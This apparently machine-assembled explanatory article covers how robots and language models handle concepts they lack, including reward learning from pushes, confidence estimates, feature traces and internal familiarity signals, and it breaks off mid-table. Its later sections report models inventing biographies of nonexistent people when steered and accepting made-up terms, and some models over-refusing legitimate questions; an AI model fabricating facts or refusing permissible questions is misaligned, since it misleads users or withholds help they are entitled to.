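# What an AI should do when it lacks the concept a person intends

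## What it means to lack the concept a person intends

When people instruct or correct an AI system, they may rely on concepts the system lacks. Roboticists often use the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table and over a laptop. The person sitting there pushes the arm aside. The robot's designers gave it measures of how upright the cup is and how short the path is, but not of distance to the laptop, so the robot cannot represent the reason for the push. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to introduce a way of teaching robots what they are missing. A language model has the same problem when someone uses a word in a sense it has never learned.

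### Features, rewards and hypotheses

A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation that a system represents. For Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, it is a function that takes the state of the scene, such as the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Their laptop feature depends only on horizontal distance from the laptop, within 30 centimetres, because coffee spilled from any height still lands on the keyboard. "Concept" is a broader term for whatever lets a system tell the cases a person means from those they do not. In robotics this is usually a feature, and in language the meaning of a word.

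A reward function scores behaviour by how well it fits what the person wants. Most of the robotics work uses a weighted sum of features, R = θ·φ, where φ is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. With two features, R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂.

Suppose the robot gives an upright cup a weight of 0.8 and a short path a weight of 0.6. The route over the laptop keeps the cup fairly upright (0.9) and is as short as possible (1.0), so its reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.32. A detour around the laptop keeps the cup just as upright but scores only 0.5 for shortness, so its reward is 1.02 and the robot goes straight across. Any other positive weights would lead to the same choice, because the two routes differ only in their shortness scores. The detour would score higher only if the robot gave shortness a negative weight, which would mean assuming that the person likes long routes.

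The person's reward function has a third term, for keeping away from the laptop. If passing over the laptop subtracts 0.9, the straight route's score drops to 0.42 and the detour scores much higher. But the robot's hypothesis space, the set of goals it can consider, contains only pairs of weights for uprightness and shortness. No pair of those weights can represent "keep away from the laptop".

Nobody tells the robot the weights, so it has to infer them from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), Google researchers used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Even under good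 conditions, the method has the well-known weakness that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but the right one is at least among the candidates.

### The noisily rational person

People are clumsy and distracted, and a robot that took every movement as a perfect expression of someone's wishes would soon run into contradictions. Researchers therefore usually assume a noisily rational person, who can do anything but is much more likely to do things that score well on their own reward function. In symbols:

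P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β · reward)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get a probability, one divides by the sum of the same quantity over everything the person could have done. The number β sets how closely behaviour follows reward. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. For example, a person whose true reward is the two-feature one above, choosing between the two routes, takes the straight one 50% of the time at β = 0, 57% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 10.

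(The notation varies. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, divide by β, so that a large β means a noisier person. Other papers use costs in place of rewards and put a minus sign in the exponent.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this formula to every kind of feedback by treating it as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. A demonstration (a full example of the task done properly) is a choice among all the movements the person could have shown. A push is a choice among all possible pushes, and the robot works out how each would have changed the rest of its path. The paper also justifies the exponential form as the least committal assumption (the maximum-entropy distribution) about a person who on average comes within a fixed margin of the best reward.

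With this model, a robot can use a push as evidence about θ. It calculates how probable the push would be under each candidate θ, multiplies that probability by how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This works well if one of the candidates is roughly right.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A robot can misread a person for quite different reasons, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

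Sometimes a request is simply ambiguous. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who demonstrates the task "throw away the can". The person might be showing how to move cans, how to reach a particular spot, or how to get the can into the trash. The robot can represent all three, so one more demonstration or a short question is enough to choose between them. Spoken or written requests to robots driven by language models can be ambiguous too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether such robots abstain when they should, instructs the model to abstain if a request could plausibly refer to several things and the model needs clarification.

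An underspecified feature is one that the robot represents but that nobody has shown it how to weigh. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching the coffee task by demonstration. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can measure that distance, but it cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to it or had too much else to attend to. If each feature has its own β, and the β for laptop distance is close to zero, the demonstrations are nearly equally likely under any weight on laptop distance.

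Good questions can fix this. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same three researchers reset the robot's belief about such a weight to a uniform distribution, then have the robot show the person pairs of movements that differ in the neglected feature. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. However, both methods start from a list of candidate features, so a robot can represent its uncertainty about the weight of laptop distance only if laptop distance is on the list.

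A feature can also be at the wrong level of generality. Peng and colleagues describe a cautious user who wants the robot to avoid electronics but never says so. If the robot has a feature only for laptops, that feature will explain every push near the laptop, and the robot will learn to keep its distance. It will seem to have learned what the user wants until someone leaves an electric drill on the table and it fails to avoid the drill. This is arguably the hardest of the four cases to notice, because nothing in the evidence looks odd before the failure.

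A concept the person relies on may also be missing entirely from the robot's hypothesis space, as in the original coffee example. The robot may still find an explanation for a push whose real reason it can't represent. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A robot with a feature for any of these can use it to fit the push and learn the wrong lesson. A robot that is trying to learn a new feature can also go wrong. In the paper's tests with a cup next to the laptop, none of the four models could learn from movements of the arm that the laptop was the thing to avoid.

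### Why ordinary uncertainty does not help

A robot can still have this problem even if it represents its own uncertainty properly, keeping a probability for every hypothesis and not committing to any too early. The two-route example shows how.

Suppose the robot considers three hypotheses about what the person cares about: only keeping the cup upright (weights 1 and 0), both features (0.8 and 0.6), or only a short path (0 and 1). Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, and β is fixed at 10. The person then pushes the arm onto the detour.

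| What the person cares about | Chance of choosing the detour | Probability after one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cup only | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Both | 4.7% | 9% | 1% |
| Short path only | 0.7% | 1% | under 0.1% |

After two pushes, the robot is 99% sure that the person does not care about path length, and further pushes will only make it more certain. This belief is false. It is also useless to the person, because if it were true the two routes would score exactly the same, so the robot may well go over the laptop again.

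The rescaling step causes this problem. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so the least bad one gains the probability that the rest lose. The winner here predicted the person's choice no better than a coin toss, but the final percentages don't show that. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

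The researchers also showed the effect on a real robot arm. The person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot only had a feature for the cup's distance from the table. With β fixed, the robot treated the pushes as evidence about that distance, changed the feature's weight, and moved along a wavering path that helped nobody. When the researchers had the robot also estimate β as a measure of how well its best hypothesis explained the person's behavior, which they call situational confidence, a demonstration about an unrepresented feature left the probability spread almost evenly over all the weightings. Without the low β that accompanied it, this even spread would look as if the robot merely needed more data.

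*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar confident error in a simulation of walkers in small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. One walker preferred pink but had not noticed that some walls had gaps, and in two of three mazes it could not reach pink without using them. A learner that inferred only rewards concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred yellow. A second learner, which also allowed for walkers who overlook the gaps, correctly inferred that it preferred pink. In this example, the walker, who stands for the person, lacks a distinction that the AI has. The second learner succeeded because the researchers knew which possibility to add.

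In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and judged it impossible to list in advance every feature that people may care about. A robot can instead learn directly from raw observations, which in principle leave nothing out, but it may then need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well, and it tends to rely on accidental correlations.

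Language models can propose candidate features from a description of the task, such as "keep coffee away from laptops", so the textbook gap is probably easier to avoid now than it was in 2020. Personal gaps are harder to avoid because general knowledge doesn't include facts like which object is someone's favourite, an example from Peng and colleagues. A richer hypothesis space also has a drawback, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues concede. The more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that a wrong one fits a given push fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the gap for ordinary human noise until it has much more evidence.

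### Four responses

Suppose the robot does suspect that a concept is missing. Researchers have proposed four things it could do.

- It can ask the person to teach the missing feature directly, for instance by guiding the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance (a feature trace).
- It can ask for demonstrations of the whole task and work out from them what mattered.
- It can defer, which means following the person's order or handing the decision back, in place of acting on its own estimate of what they want.
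- It can continue conservatively, carrying on with the task while limiting what it learns from the unexplained push or what its actions could damage.

In practice these overlap. The robot of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first learns the new feature, then returns to the original push to decide how much weight to give it. Merker and colleagues have the robot say in words which features it is unsure of before it requests more demonstrations. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) feeds all three kinds of input into a single learner and tests it with the laptop, table or cup feature removed. An early proposal for conservative learning, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), already acknowledged that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature.

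How a robot should respond when it cannot explain what a person is doing also depends on the setting. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying an object with a person should stop and ask, while a robot doing its own task near someone might do better to ignore the person's push and continue.

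## How a system can notice that none of its concepts fit

The robot must detect that a concept may be missing before it can begin any of the four responses. It can't do this with Bayes' rule alone, so it must also check whether its best explanation fits the evidence well.

### An order that no weights can explain

Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough to show that none of a system's concepts fit. Milli and colleagues give the example of a robot with two features and three possible actions, whose feature values are [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. Suppose the actions are fetching a small light cup, a medium cup and a large heavy cup, and the features are size and heaviness. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the small cup scores −(θ₁ + θ₂), the medium cup scores 0 and the large cup scores θ₁ + θ₂. The large cup scores highest if the weights add up to more than zero, the small cup scores highest if they add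 up to less than zero, and all three tie if they add up to exactly zero, so no weights make the medium cup the single best choice.

A person who orders the medium cup, and means it, must therefore care about something the robot cannot represent. It may be their favourite cup, or they may like things of moderate size, a preference that no weighted sum of size and heaviness can express. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that acts on its own estimate of the weights will not carry out such an order, because no weights make the medium cup the best choice.

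A robot with many features can rarely get this kind of proof. If each action is a point on a graph with the features as its axes, the orders that no set of weights can explain are the ones whose points lie between or inside the others, as the medium cup lies on the line between the small one and the large one. Extra features spread the points out. With ten actions and nine or more features, every action is normally at a corner of the shape the points form, so the robot can explain any single order by finding weights that make that action the best.

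The proof also assumes that people never make mistakes. If they are only noisily rational, an order for the medium cup could be a slip. Repeated orders make that less believable, because even the weights that fit them best make the three cups equally likely, so the chance of ten medium orders in a row is at most (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Milli and colleagues also use repeated orders, and look for missing features by checking how often the robot would have obeyed. To judge a single push or demonstration from a fallible person, the robot needs a graded measure of fit.

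### Estimating β along with the weights

To estimate situational confidence, Bobu and colleagues have the robot keep a grid with a column for every candidate θ and a row for every candidate β. Each cell holds the probability of that pair. After it sees what the person did, it updates every cell:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Here b is the belief before the behaviour and b′ is the belief after it. In the experiments with demonstrations, the grid had 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally probable at the start. The researchers used 1,500 sample movements to represent everything else the person could have done. Each sample was the best movement for a random set of weights. They admit they cannot justify this choice in theory, but it worked well in practice.

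The researchers fix the length of every set of weights (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at 1. Otherwise β couldn't be interpreted, because a robot could double all the weights, halve β and make exactly the same predictions.

The cup example illustrates how the estimate behaves under the hypothesis that the person cares only about size, θ = (1, 0). The parameter β has three possible values, which start out equally probable.

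| β | Chance of ordering medium | Probability of this β after five medium orders | Chance of ordering large | Probability of this β after five large orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 82% | 37% | 1% |
| 1 | 24% | 18% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 88% |

Under this hypothesis, someone who keeps ordering the large cup appears to like size and choose reliably, so β = 10 is the most probable value, while someone who keeps ordering the medium cup appears to choose almost at random, which lowers the estimate of β. Any other mix of positive weights lowers it even faster. (Weights that cancel exactly would make the cups tie and leave β undecided, but Bobu and colleagues allow only positive weights.) The robot can therefore flag that none of its concepts fit when the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ on its list. The threshold depends on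 the task, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated movements.

The robot tells a missing concept from a clumsy person by checking whether β, its confidence in the demonstration, is low for every θ. Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations of moving a cup. A perfect, computer-generated demonstration of staying close to the table, a known feature, put most of the probability on the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less tidy version still pointed to the right weights, but with a lower β. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body produced the lowest values of β, because the robot had no feature for that.

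### Tests with twelve demonstrators

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It first interpreted each demonstration separately and then all 12 together.

When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop and lowered the most probable β for the whole set to about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration. The robot still identified the right weights from the whole set, and was more confident in them than after one demonstration.

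When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot found no good explanation. A single demonstration gave low β for every set of weights, and all 12 together pushed the probability further towards the lowest values. More evidence rightly made the robot more confident that no set of weights fit, whereas a robot with a fixed β would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

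The method failed when the researchers changed where the person started. People again protected their bodies, but some of the paths that led away from the body now also led away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop, so it did not flag a missing concept. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and those demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, though it still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

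This correlated-feature failure is more worrying than ordinary noise because the person has done nothing wrong and the robot has no reason to ask for help. The robot recovered because the paths it was shown varied. Twelve copies of the misleading path would only have strengthened the mistake. A robot in someone's kitchen, where the laptop and the chair are always in the same places, may be shown nearly the same path each time.

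The method can also err in the other direction. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a single demonstration left the robot unsure, even though it had a feature for that goal. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the optimal movement was to drop straight down and then slide along just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. They shared the goal that the feature encoded but had a different idea of how to achieve it well, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to settle on the right weights with reasonable confidence.

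### A faster test for pushes

Updating a whole grid takes too long when someone is pushing a moving arm and expects it to react. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without considering θ. They assume that the person first decides how the push should change the features, such as bringing the cup 10 centimetres closer to the table, and then looks for an easy push that achieves it.

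The robot works out how the actual push, u, would bend the rest of its path and what feature values the new path would have. It then searches for the gentlest push, u\*, that would have produced the same feature values. Both pushes have the same effect on everything the robot can represent, so the reward terms cancel whatever the weights are, and only the difference in effort remains. Up to a constant, the log-probability of the push is

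(k/2) · log β − β · λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

where k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven, for an arm with seven joints), ‖u‖² measures its effort and λ sets how much the person minds effort. The value of β that makes this largest is the estimate, written β̂:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push that wastes 0.1 units of effort gives β̂ = 35, and one that wastes 10 units gives 0.35.

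Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the table. A person who wants the cup lower presses straight down, which is close to the gentlest way to lower it, so β̂ is high. Another person twists the arm to stop the cup from tilting, and the twist happens to lower the cup slightly. This is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so β̂ is low, which suggests that the person meant to correct something else. Because people often disturb several features by accident, the robot computes a separate β̂ for each feature.

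To test this, the researchers asked twelve more people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, using one push per run. The robot followed a fixed path and learned nothing. The researchers then varied which features they assumed the robot had, so the same recorded push could be explainable in one analysis and unexplainable in another. Estimates were significantly higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and clustered near zero for unexplainable ones.

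That p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but β̂ is still a poor guide to any single push. By the standard conversion from F, whether the robot can explain a push accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. Some people push more skilfully than others, so explainable pushes produced a wide range of values, and the clumsy ones look much like pushes about an unknown feature. Instead of setting a hard cut-off, the researchers use the recorded pushes to convert each β̂ into a probability that the robot can explain the push. That probability determines how much the robot learns from the push. Estimating these probabilities required examples labelled with the true reason for each push. The researchers had those labels because they had told the participants what to correct, but a household would not have them.

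The same recordings show why even a weak signal is useful. When people pushed the robot to correct a feature it didn't know about, their pushes still changed the features it did know by amounts too large to ignore, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences that nobody had.

### What low confidence leaves open

A high β is weak evidence that the robot isn't missing a feature, because a robot with many features can usually explain any single input. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem. Exposing a wrong explanation requires examples from varied situations, so adding features makes gaps rarer but harder to detect.

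A low β is also ambiguous. It means that the person did not behave as the robot's model predicts, but the fault could lie in the model's list of features or in its noisily rational formula, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell which. Someone who has a tremor, changes their mind halfway through, or has their own idea of a graceful way to lower a cup could produce a low β even in a robot that already has every feature it needs. If the robot then asked to be taught a new feature, the person would have none to teach. A more modest question, such as whether the push had a purpose that the robot has missed, would be suitable whether or not a feature is missing.

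β also cannot single out a feature that the robot has but was never shown how to weigh, for which researchers look instead at how much the feature varies between demonstrations. And all of these experiments used one simple task and a handful of features. How well the method would work in a robot with hundreds of them is unknown.

### Unknown names inside a language model

A language model has no list of weights to check, but researchers have found that its internal activity differs when it processes words and names it has never learned.

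Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) studied small versions of Google's Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate components. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same components distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One of the components for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

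These components affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" component, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers also found that the "unknown" component works partly by reducing attention to the name in the later parts of the model that retrieve facts about it. The effects on refusal were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

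Later work found similar signals elsewhere. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and measured the models' activity before they began to answer. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. The accuracy of the answers was distinct from this ability and changed differently with model size.

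Telling famous names from invented ones is an easy test. A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real Polish names, from very popular to barely known, and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored a real name higher than an invented one 86–93% of the time. A classifier that used only the letters of the names did so up to 79% of the time, so some of the signal may come from spelling. In the models with extra training on Polish, the signal also rose with a name's popularity, but in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it hardly did.

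The correlated-feature failure seems to have a counterpart in Claude, Anthropic's language model. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that the company's researchers, using tools that trace the flow of information inside its models, found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default and that "known entity" circuits can override this. Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made up details about him once the researchers added signals of familiarity. A reader's review by ht0324, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, adds that a name such as Andrej Karpathy's may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the facts to answer. As with the robot that mistook care for the body for care for the laptop, a near match is enough to keep the system from detecting that something is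 missing.

### Whether the signal changes behaviour

In many models, the familiarity signal has no visible effect on behavior. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from each of the four largest models. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM never declined to answer, although all three had internal activity that distinguished real names from invented ones. Only Gemma-4-12B declined, and its refusals depended on the type of question as much as on the signal. It refused 52–64% of questions about real people but 3% of those about real cities, which looks more like general caution about biographies than a response to unfamiliar names.

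Manipulating the signal can still change how often Gemma refuses to answer. Shifting the model's activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. The opposite shift cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent, fictitious biographies. Brzezinka applied the shift throughout the answer, so the experiment does not establish that Gemma normally uses the signal this way. For models that never decline, he suggests an external check that reads the signal before the model answers and sends unfamiliar questions to a search tool. This check would take little computation, but methods that examine the finished answer were better on average at predicting mistakes. The best of them samples five answers and measures how much they disagree.

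Behavioural tests also show that models can recognise a term as unknown but fail to act on that recognition. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those with no match in a collection of over two trillion words and word fragments. Six widely used small models wrongly accepted these inventions 16% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33% of the time when asked what they meant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the invented technical terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 35% of them when asked what they meant. It did about equally badly on both questions for invented names of events and works.

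People who use an unfamiliar word usually ask the model to do something with it without first asking whether it exists, and the models failed more often on requests of this kind. Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version explained 51% of the invented terms, while the 8-billion-parameter version explained 26%. The models that abstained most often also tended to abstain more on real, common concepts, so some of their success came from general caution.

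A system can also recognise every word in a request that has no sensible reading. The model-ranking service Arena reports results on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real professional terminology in ways that make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while GPT-5.4 reached 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Models often did worse when allowed to reason for longer, possibly because training in reasoning rewards solving whatever problem is set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three language models that graded the answers, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution.

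Some models have recently become much better at rejecting nonsense prompts. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted at least half of them, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. In Arena's figures, Claude's rejection rate rose from 43% with Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that developers can train a model to notice when none of its concepts fit. All of these models have newer successors.

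Both benchmarks reward a model for rejecting the question, but a person whose concept is unfamiliar to the model may need something else. A private name for a dish means something to the family that uses it, but it would have no matches in any collection of text. A web search, which Jung and Gonen found often helps models abstain, would also find nothing. A model would pass *PhantomBench* whether it said there is no such dish or asked what goes into it, but only asking would help it learn what the name means.

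## The case for asking the person to teach the missing feature

When a robot cannot explain why a person pushed it, Bobu and colleagues think it should ask the person directly to teach the missing feature. They think asking for a demonstration of the whole task would misdirect the person's effort.

A demonstration mixes everything the person cares about. Someone who carries the cup around the laptop also keeps it upright and avoids needless detours, and the robot must work out from that one movement what mattered and how much. If the person teaches the missing feature by itself, the robot can learn the feature first and how much it matters afterwards. The person can also move the arm to places a good demonstration would avoid, such as directly above the laptop, so the robot gets evidence about bad positions. And when the person moves the arm from "much too close" to "far enough", the robot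 can rank all the positions along the way, while a demonstration is evidence only about the path as a whole.

The argument assumes that people know what they want to teach. Bobu and colleagues consider this fair because the person has just pushed the robot's arm to correct something. The alternatives at the time were also poor. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same method, points out that a robot that found it lacked a feature could previously only ignore the push or stop working.

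### Three kinds of question

The idea that a robot should ask about features predates this method. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) sorts a robot's possible questions into three kinds. In a label question, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration question, it sets up a situation, such as an unusual starting position for its hand, and asks the person to show the task from there. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task in general terms, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters. Cakmak and Thomaz borrowed feature questions from software that sorts documents, where asking someone whether a word is a strong sign of a category is much quicker than having them read and label documents one by one.

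In a study of which kind of question people themselves use, 12 people watched two videos of each of four tabletop tasks, which were abstract versions of making a sandwich, sorting laundry, adding salt, and scooping and pouring. They could ask questions before and while they tried each task, and they asked about 41 questions on average. Feature questions, which took four forms, made up 82% of these, label questions 14%, and demonstration questions 4%.

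| Form of feature question | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does this matter? | Does my grip on the block matter? | 28% |
| Does it have to be like this? | Are the small circles always one red and some blue? | 35% |
| Can it be like this? | Can I do the movement without tilting the block? | 27% |
| What can it be? | How far do I lower it? | 10% |

People may have asked few demonstration questions partly because they could replay the two videos whenever they liked. But they could also have asked to see the task in a new situation, and they hardly ever did.

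In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink by moving its arm, and then answered two scripted questions about each skill. Thirteen of them thought the feature questions were the smartest, and 11 thought the demonstration questions were the least smart. One person explained that the feature questions suggested a grasp of the task's constraints and not just of trajectories. Label questions took about 3 seconds to answer, feature questions 7 and demonstration questions 24. (The figure for feature questions falls to 4 seconds without the few people who needed a question repeated.)

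Simon asked only one kind of question about each skill, so the skills may explain some of these differences. A question that seems smart may also teach a robot very little. Simon's questions did not feed into any learning algorithm, and the participants disagreed about which kind of question would be most informative. Cakmak and Thomaz still recommend that robots rely mainly on feature questions, but they warn that these are the hardest to generate automatically in terms that people understand.

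### Questions about features the robot already has

Some later robots ask feature questions alongside comparisons. In a comparison, a person sees two movements and says which is better, which is easy to answer but gives the robot at most one bit of information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), a simulated car also asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. The car had seven features, so the two questions together had 14 possible answers and could provide up to 3.8 bits.

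To learn from the second answer, the robot needs a model of how people choose a feature. Basu and colleagues again assume a noisily rational person:

P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β · θ_f · |difference in f between the two movements|)

A person is likely to name a feature if they give it a high weight and the two movements differ a lot in it. In the coffee example, the straight route and the detour are equally upright and differ by 0.5 in shortness. Someone with a weight of 0.6 on shortness and a β of 10 would name shortness 95% of the time, while someone who cares only about an upright cup would name it 50% of the time.

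In simulation, these richer questions helped the car learn faster than comparisons alone, even when the answers were noisy. Ten people then answered 20 questions of each type and judged the resulting driving styles in ten test scenes. They chose the style learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. A pilot study suggested that people also compared more accurately when they had to give a reason. β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which raises the chance of choosing an option that is better by 0.5 units of reward from 69% to 94%. The researchers caution that the richer method also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

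Merker and colleagues' robot shows people pairs of movements that differ in a neglected feature, names that feature, and asks them to focus on it when choosing. The robot then assumes that no other feature influenced the answer (it sets their βs to zero), so the answer cannot change weights that earlier demonstrations had settled. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the weights the robot learned, and they helped more when the robot also used its uncertainty about neglected features to choose its questions. The researchers had previously used similar explanations to ask for more demonstrations, but they now object that this puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to show the feature.

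None of these questions can add a feature to the robot's list. Someone who prefers the detour because of the laptop would have to answer Basu and colleagues' second question with "uprightness" or "shortness". If they said "shortness", the only listed feature in which the routes differ, the robot would treat their answer as evidence that they like short paths and their choice of the detour as evidence that they don't. Basu and colleagues also let people say they didn't know, which improved learning in simulation. But if the person gave that answer here, the robot would skip the question and learn nothing about the laptop.

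Broader questions can help with a concept that the robot does not yet have. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, taught a system nine spatial concepts, including "above", "near", "upright" and "in front of". Before learning each one from labelled examples, the system asked three things:

- Does the concept concern a single object?
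- Does it depend on the objects' absolute positions and orientations, or on how they stand relative to each other?
- Do the objects' sizes matter?

Each answer let the system discard some of its input. For "upright", it could ignore the second object. With the three answers, the system learned all nine concepts considerably faster, whether the examples came from random scenes or from a balanced set like one a good teacher might choose.

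A computer supplied all the answers in this study, and real people may find such questions harder than they look. The researchers defined "near" by distance alone, with a cut-off at 30 centimetres, so the correct answer to whether size matters was no. But many people would call two lorries near each other at a distance they would consider far for two cups.

During the laundry task, one of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants asked whether colour was the only criterion or whether there were other requirements. A robot that lacks a concept needs to ask this sort of question, and it can do so without having any idea what the other requirement is. The person then needs a way to convey a feature that the robot cannot yet represent, and feature traces serve this purpose.

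### From an unexplained push to a request for traces

Bobu and colleagues call their method Feature Expansive Reward Learning, or FERL. When a person pushes the robot's arm during a task, the robot checks β̂, its confidence in its existing features. If β̂ is above a threshold, the robot adjusts its weights as usual. Otherwise, it pauses and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.1 and did not tune it extensively. With seven joints and λ = 1, as in the earlier example, a push would have to waste more than 35 units of effort to trigger a request. Because clumsiness also lowers β̂, the robot will sometimes ask for a lesson when the person has no missing feature to teach. Its questions may also make people impatient. In earlier work, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, particularly ones they consider bad.

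A feature trace requires only that the person move the robot's arm steadily from where the feature is strongest to where it is weakest. For the laptop, they start above it at several heights and move outwards in several directions. For "upright", they start with the cup upside down and turn it the right way up. For personal space, they start right in front of someone and move away, going further to the front than to the sides. Asking the person to score positions from 0 to 1 instead would take a very large number of scores, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

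### How one trace yields hundreds of comparisons

The robot represents the new feature as a small neural network, φ, that takes in the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it and returns a single number. These numbers are arbitrary at first, and training has to make them decrease along every trace.

To do this, the robot splits each trace into pairs of states. If s comes before s′ in a trace, φ(s) should be higher than φ(s′). The robot models the chance that s has more of the feature as

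P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and adjusts the network to reduce the ordering loss, which is the sum of −log P(s ≻ s′) over all the pairs. If the network gives the earlier state 0.8 and the later one 0.3, P is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If it has the two values the wrong way round, P is 0.38 and the pair adds 0.97. Because the loss uses probabilities, someone whose hand wobbles back towards the laptop for a moment does not ruin the lesson.

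A trace of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. The traces in the experiments averaged about 31 states, which gives 465 pairs each.

| Traces of 31 states | Ordered pairs | Pairs of starts and ends |
|---|---|---|
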